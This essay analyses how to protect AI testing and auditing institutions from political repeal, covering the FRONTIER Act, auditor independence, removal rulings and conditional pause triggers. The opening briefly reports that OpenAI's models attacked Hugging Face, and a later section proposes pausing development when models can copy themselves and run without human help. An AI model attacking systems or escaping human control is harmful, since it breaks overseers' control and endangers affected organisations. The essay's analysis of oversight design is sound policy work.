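The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

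### Who pays the auditors?

Private auditors are attractive as extra providers of oversight because an election doesn't directly remove a company, but they need customers and could stay in business without finding any problems. Under the Illinois law, each developer will hire and pay its own auditor from 2028. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble and only the distant threat of a lawsuit discourages developers from hiring one that approves everything.

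The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is meant to prevent this while still letting developers choose and pay those who check them. The bill as printed would bar a large developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Verifiers, who examine the very largest developers, would have to disclose where their money comes from and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. That would give verifiers a strong reason to report what they find.

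King expects competition to help too, since no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but developers may also avoid verifiers known for being strict. He also hopes the market will attract engineers who used to work at the big AI companies, but they may find it awkward to demonstrate their independence from the industry.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies that opted in. It would also collect fees from those companies and use the money to support new auditing firms. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing a developer, because the developer couldn't reward it with the next contract. The proposal borrows from financial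 auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' books.

The opt-in fee is a weak point because a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could presumably stop paying. A compulsory fee would solve that but would require a law and create more opponents. The clearinghouse would also make auditors less independent of politics, though more independent of industry. If ten firms relied on one federal office for their accreditation, income and assignments, closing that office would stop all ten, so they would count as a single provider in the model. If states, foreign regulators and insurers also accepted the accreditation, the firms could continue without the clearinghouse, though probably with fewer customers.

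Splitting work among many firms could also leave nobody responsible for the whole system, as happened with local audit in England. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry. The GAO works for Congress, so a hostile commerce secretary couldn't stop those reports.

### Keeping data, methods and people

Shortening the rebuild time is politically easier than the other approaches because nobody has to protect an unpopular institution. The benefit depends on which parts are already in place, and trained staff help much more than documents. Suppose a new testing body must spend three years hiring and training staff, then a year developing methods, and then a year negotiating access to models, for a total of five years. If the old body had published its methods, the new one would need four years, and testing's long-run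 share would rise only from 71% to 76%. If trained staff were also available, it would need just one year, and the share would be 93%.

Those people need somewhere to work in the meantime. Licensed verifiers would employ some of them, so a private audit market could be worth having for its staff even if some of its audits were weak. Universities could employ others, but academics rarely have enough computing power to study large models. The June draft would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing and data. The research such a programme supports is valuable even if CAISSI never closes, whereas a team kept idle as a reserve would soon lose its skills.

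Public data are easier to protect. CAISSI could deposit each result, with the settings needed to repeat the test, at several universities and a foreign institute on the day of publication. It would then not lose its archive along with its website, as the famine-warning network did, and a successor could continue the series instead of starting a new one.

Some oversight material has to stay confidential. If testers publish their current questions, developers can train models on them and get good scores that mean little. Testers could publish general methods and retired questions, and leave sealed copies of the current ones with another institution. Incident reports may contain trade secrets or describe flaws that attackers could use, and each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. Sending full reports to a few state attorneys general and publishing anonymised totals seems a reasonable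 balance.

Tests that need secret information are the hardest to provide a backup for. Judging whether a model would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon takes secret knowledge of which details matter, and the National Security Agency's tests of hacking ability are also classified. Universities and most private auditors can't take over this work, so the backup would have to be another body whose staff have security clearance, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories or a close ally's institute. The June draft would have brought national laboratories into a programme that tests AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, though the same president would control both the laboratories and CAISSI. An American election would affect the British institute less, but the institute would need the American government's permission to see the most sensitive material.

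## What should be hard to repeal, and what should be easy to change?

Backup institutions help after a government has closed a testing body, but the law can also make the body harder to close. Legislators have to decide which parts of AI oversight to protect, because protecting a rule from a hostile future government also keeps voters from correcting it.

### Designing for defeat

The political scientist Terry Moe developed the best-known theory of why politicians protect agencies. A group that wins power can build almost any agency it likes, but it "does not own what it creates", because its opponents may soon be in charge. So it protects the agency in advance by writing detailed laws that leave little room for reinterpretation, hiring professionals who will defend their autonomy, limiting the number of political appointees and giving the courts a larger role.

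These protections make the agency less effective. Rules that stop an opponent from redirecting an agency also stop its founders from fixing it, and Moe thought the founders would never choose such designs on technical grounds. Opponents also demand concessions before the law passes, and they often want the agency to fail. Wikisum's *Moe*, reading notes on his 1989 essay, gives the example of the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Labour unions burdened it with awkward provisions to force it to act, while businesses obtained a fragmented structure.

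Moe's theory fits the United States best. So many people there can block a bill that a law, once passed, usually stays. A British government with a majority can repeal a statute about as easily as its predecessor passed it, so a founding statute would protect the UK's AI Security Institute less than one would protect the American testing unit.

Some evidence suggests that officials plan for losing power. Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic Subdelegation* found that political appointees in the US government hand more power to civil servants who share their views, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over.

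But fear of losing power can also make politicians more restrained. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) showed this with a model of parties that face each other repeatedly. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the governing party gains 1 from abolishing a rival's programme but loses 3 if the rival wins the next election and retaliates. The governing party then does better to leave the programme alone if its chance of losing the election is above one in three. A party with a 10% chance of defeat would abolish the programme, because its expected loss from retaliation is only 0.3. At 50%, the expected loss is 1.5, so the party would keep the programme.

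In de Figueiredo's model, when one side usually wins, only the side that usually loses protects its programmes from repeal, since it may not get another chance. AI safety advocates are a small part of any coalition that might govern, so they should be strongly tempted to do the same.

### Six protections and the ways round them

The table compares the main legal protections available in the United States.

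| Protection | What it makes harder | How a determined government gets round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | Officials ignoring the policy under the same president | The next president revokes it with one signature |
| Statute | Formal abolition without a vote in Congress | Leaves posts empty, withholds money or reads duties narrowly |
| Multi-member board | A sudden change of direction under one new leader | Removes members or leaves seats vacant |
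| Fixed terms | Routine replacement of leaders after an election | Dismisses them early, which the courts now mostly allow |
| Protected funding | Cuts in the annual budget | Declines to collect the money or changes the formula |
| Treaty | Dropping a commitment without notice to other countries | Gives notice and withdraws |

Protected funding did not safeguard the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders. Congress let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators couldn't withhold its funding each year. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request the next instalment and told staff to stop work. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Ordinary funding is no safer. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion in foreign aid frozen, although Congress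 had approved the spending.

Some programs are vulnerable because they depend on a contract. Security teams around the world use a US-funded catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, to identify software flaws. In April 2025, the contract to run it came within a day of expiring. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to put the federal cybersecurity agency's role into law after this "contracting fiasco". Such a law would help only if someone also renewed the contract on time.

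A duty to publish is somewhat easier to enforce, because everyone can see when a report is late, but that may not be enough. A 1990 law requires a national climate assessment at least every four years. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the scientists writing the next one, and that summer the website with the earlier assessments went offline.

A statute also cannot make good people stay. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models what happens when presidents impose policies that civil servants dislike. Moderates who care about policy tend to quit, while people with more extreme views may wait for the next president. If power keeps alternating between presidents with opposing extreme views, the agency ends up with extremists and people who do little work. This result is theoretical, but no rule against dismissal would prevent such a loss.

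A treaty would add pressure from other countries to stay in, since they might lose access to American test results if the United States left. But President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, without a Senate vote. Even so, a notice period would give testers time to copy their data and find other employers.

### Who can fire the testers?

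Fixed terms became a much weaker protection against dismissal on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had let Congress limit dismissals to reasons such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar boards at will.

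The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and the Court reasoned that anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. An agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should get an exemption.

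An AI regulator that could suspend models would clearly exercise executive power, so a president could replace its leaders at will. A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better legal argument for protecting its leaders from removal. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power. But his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, which are very different from a testing laboratory. The argument would also weaken if the testers could force developers to hand over their models.

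The Court didn't decide whether Congress can still restrict the firing of officials whom a department head appoints, and the ruling may also affect job protections for ordinary civil servants. Both issues matter for the US testing unit because the White House removed one of its directors after four days and its technical staff would be hard to replace.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members present), a supermajority vote or particular procedures before an agency acts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of these requirements make action harder, so they suit restrictions much better than testing. If four of a board's five members had to approve the withdrawal of a model, one party would find it difficult to use the board against its opponents. But a president could stop a testing body that needed a quorum by leaving seats empty.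 The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

Congress could also put a small testing team in the GAO, whose head has a 15-year term and whom the president can't dismiss. That would protect the team from a president but not from Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

The testing unit has no founding statute, but the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give it one. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the broader June draft, introduced the bill with co-sponsors from both parties on 18 June, when the unit was still called CAISI. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The full House had not voted on it by late August, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026), and like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January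 2027 if it hasn't passed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* describes a separate bipartisan bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would also authorise the unit.

The House bill would protect the center's existence better than its independence. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went to the committee, would require the commerce secretary to establish the center within NIST. Its director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Those powers might have given the center more influence over the June order against Anthropic. The secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on the center's work, its staff shortages and any new AI capabilities that could affect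 national security.

But the secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term. The director "may" publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, so another pause in public reports would be legal.

Money was the main disagreement in committee. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress provided for 2026, though Congress would still have to approve the spending separately. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a limit of 15 on the technical experts the center could hire under special pay rules. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers.

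The text also denies the center any regulatory power and bars every level of government from regulating an activity based on information a developer provided about it. Moe would expect opponents of regulation to demand such terms. The terms also have a legitimate purpose, since developers will show testers more if they don't fear punishment. But if a developer revealed that its model could help build a weapon, officials might be unable to act on the information. It's unclear whether the ban would cover the center's own test results. If it did, Congress couldn't use those results to trigger a restriction.

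MeriTalk described Obernolte's original plan as making the center's work permanent, but the committee text would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law early in 2027, it would expire early in 2032, several months before its last year of authorised funding ends. The center could presumably continue without a statute, as it does now, but an administration could then close it without asking Congress.

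### Restrictions with a trigger and an exit

Legal protection matters less if few people want to abolish the regime. One way to limit resentment is to write rules that impose large costs only when somebody has measured a danger.

A law creating a conditional pause might list the tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help. If a model reliably completed 80% of them, its developer would have to stop training anything stronger. The developer could resume once outside testers had tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. An unconditional pause would stop all developers at a fixed date or model size, regardless of test results.

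Supporters of conditional pauses argue that safety researchers would get to study more powerful models before development stopped. People who disagree about how close the danger is might still agree on what to do if it appears, and developers wouldn't have to give anything up when the law passed. But campaigners find "stop unless the tests show otherwise" harder to explain than "stop". Developers may also aim just below the threshold, and a model could be dangerous in a way the tests miss.

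Some advocates of slowing AI doubt that any legislature will manage to write such a rule, since governments have mostly used computing power as their threshold, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A trigger can also lose support just as it is about to matter, as happened in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. That is a reason to put the trigger in law, where the company it restrains can't change it alone.

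Even an accurate test would cause many unnecessary pauses if dangerous models were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the models tested are dangerous, and that the test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. For every 1,000 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so only 27% of the pauses would be justified. Requiring a second, independent test of the same quality to confirm each result would raise that to 87%, but the two tests together would catch only 81% of dangerous models. A sensible compromise would be a delay of a few weeks after the first positive test, and a longer pause only if further tests confirmed the danger or the developer refused to cooperate.

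A restriction should also come with stated conditions for lifting it. Anthropic complained that the June order gave no specific details of the security concern, which made it hard to know what would satisfy the government. A better order would name the dangerous ability, the evidence needed to lift the restriction, and the date by which officials must respond.

Independent reviews can help people trust evidence that they can't see. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior lawyer, can read secret material and reports every year on how officials have used their powers. A reviewer of the AI regime could do the same with classified tests. The reviewer could also publish figures on the regime's burdens, including the length of delays and the money developers spend on compliance. Opponents would certainly quote those figures, but if none were published, they could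 quote much larger guesses. There is little direct evidence that these features prevent resentment, though research on ice forecasts suggests that people cope better with false alarms when they know the odds.

### Renewed consent or an easy kill?

An expiry date forces supporters of a law to make their case again. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the US government broad surveillance powers, some of them temporary. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of these temporary powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The power was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress couldn't ignore the issue. After a brief lapse, it passed a narrower version that ended the bulk collection. The expiry date worked well here because it led legislators to remove the part many people resented while keeping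 a power they thought useful.

But an expiry date lets opponents win by doing nothing. The 1994 federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles was set to expire after ten years. Polls in 2004 showed that most Americans wanted to keep it, but congressional leaders let it expire without a vote in the House.

Information laws can expire the same way. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later in the bill that ended a government shutdown. Most of Congress supported the law, but Senator Rand Paul had resisted a simple renewal because he wanted new limits on the cybersecurity agency, which he accused of censorship. The dispute over disinformation could affect the law only because it needed renewal.

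The risk from an expiry date depends on how likely renewal is. If a body must be renewed every five years and has an 80% chance each time, the expiry date alone is equivalent to a risk of ending of about 4.4% a year (0.8^(1/5) ≈ 0.956). That is higher than the average American agency's historical annual risk of ending for any reason. A five-year expiry date could therefore easily cancel the benefit of giving the testing unit a statute.

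More contested measures can be given shorter terms. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June draft would have imposed a disputed ban on state AI laws for three years but extended the information-sharing law through fiscal 2035. Congress could also promise a vote before a law expires, so that opponents would have to vote openly against it. For testing and reporting, regular scheduled reviews without an expiry date would be safer, because the work would continue if legislators couldn't agree.

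### The case against entrenchment

Protecting a rule from a future government also protects it from the voters who elected that government. Most decisions by public officials involve trade-offs between people's values, and democracies have a strong presumption that the majority should settle them. Stephenson (2008) calls this argument simple, powerful and intuitive, but disputes its conclusion. Presidents may match the majority's views on average, but each one is usually somewhat to one side of the majority. An agency with moderate protection changes course less with each president, so its decisions may stay closer to what most people want. This is a good argument for slowing changes down, but not for making them impossible.

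Entrenching a rule is also risky when knowledge changes quickly. A law that fixed Biden's computing threshold in 2023, for example, might have missed smaller models that later became as capable as the ones it covered. The CAISI bill sensibly has officials define which systems it covers and update the definition as needed.

Protecting an agency from political control can itself cause a backlash. From the beginning, opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau objected to its separate funding and to a director whom the president couldn't easily dismiss, as well as to its rules. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissing the director. The bureau would have had opponents anyway because it regulated banks, but its protections gave them an argument that people with no interest in banking could accept.

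Protecting information gathering from repeal seems easier to justify than protecting restrictions. Voters still decide what to do with the information, and it can show them that a restriction was a mistake. A government that wanted to loosen the rules would need test results as much as one that wanted to tighten them.

This argument is only partly right, because information can threaten people too. In the 1990s the CDC paid for research on gun injuries, which opponents of gun control saw as advocacy. In 1996 Congress barred the agency from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control and redirected the $2.6 million it had been spending on the research. The wording didn't forbid research, but the CDC largely stopped funding it, and Congress provided no dedicated money again for more than twenty years. Trump likewise ended compulsory reporting on AI training and safety tests but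 kept voluntary testing. Compulsory disclosure takes up companies' time and can expose secrets, so it needs a stronger justification than measuring models that are already public.

Some restrictions may also deserve more protection than the argument allows. Officials can usually restore a restriction they lifted too early, but nobody can take back a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. An automatic expiry date on a restriction against releasing weights would therefore be dangerous, even if ending the restriction turned out to be right.

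### One way to divide the functions

An imaginary American law could protect the basic duties and leave the details easy to change.

| Function | Hard to repeal | Easy to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and measuring models | Duty to test, access to models, publication dates | Choice of tests and models |
| Incident reporting | Duty to report, yearly public totals | Definitions, forms and deadlines |
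| Safety frameworks | Duty to publish an honest one | Required contents |
| Audits | Auditors' independence from developers | Standards and frequency |
| Power to restrict models | Written reasons, appeals and independent review | Each restriction, which ends after 90 days unless officials renew it |

Suppose that in late 2028 two tests show that a model can help amateurs make a dangerous virus, and the commerce secretary suspends the model's release. In January 2029 a new president takes office after campaigning against the suspension. The president could let most such orders lapse at the next 90-day deadline, and so would have no need to attack the testers. The president could still damage the testing body by leaving its posts empty, but the body would then miss its next publication date, and Congress and the states would know within weeks that something was wrong.

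The law would need one exception. If a developer planned to release the model's weights, the suspension would continue until the testers had repeated their tests and published a summary, or until a short legal deadline passed. The president could then lift it whatever the summary showed, but the public would know the findings before the release became irreversible.
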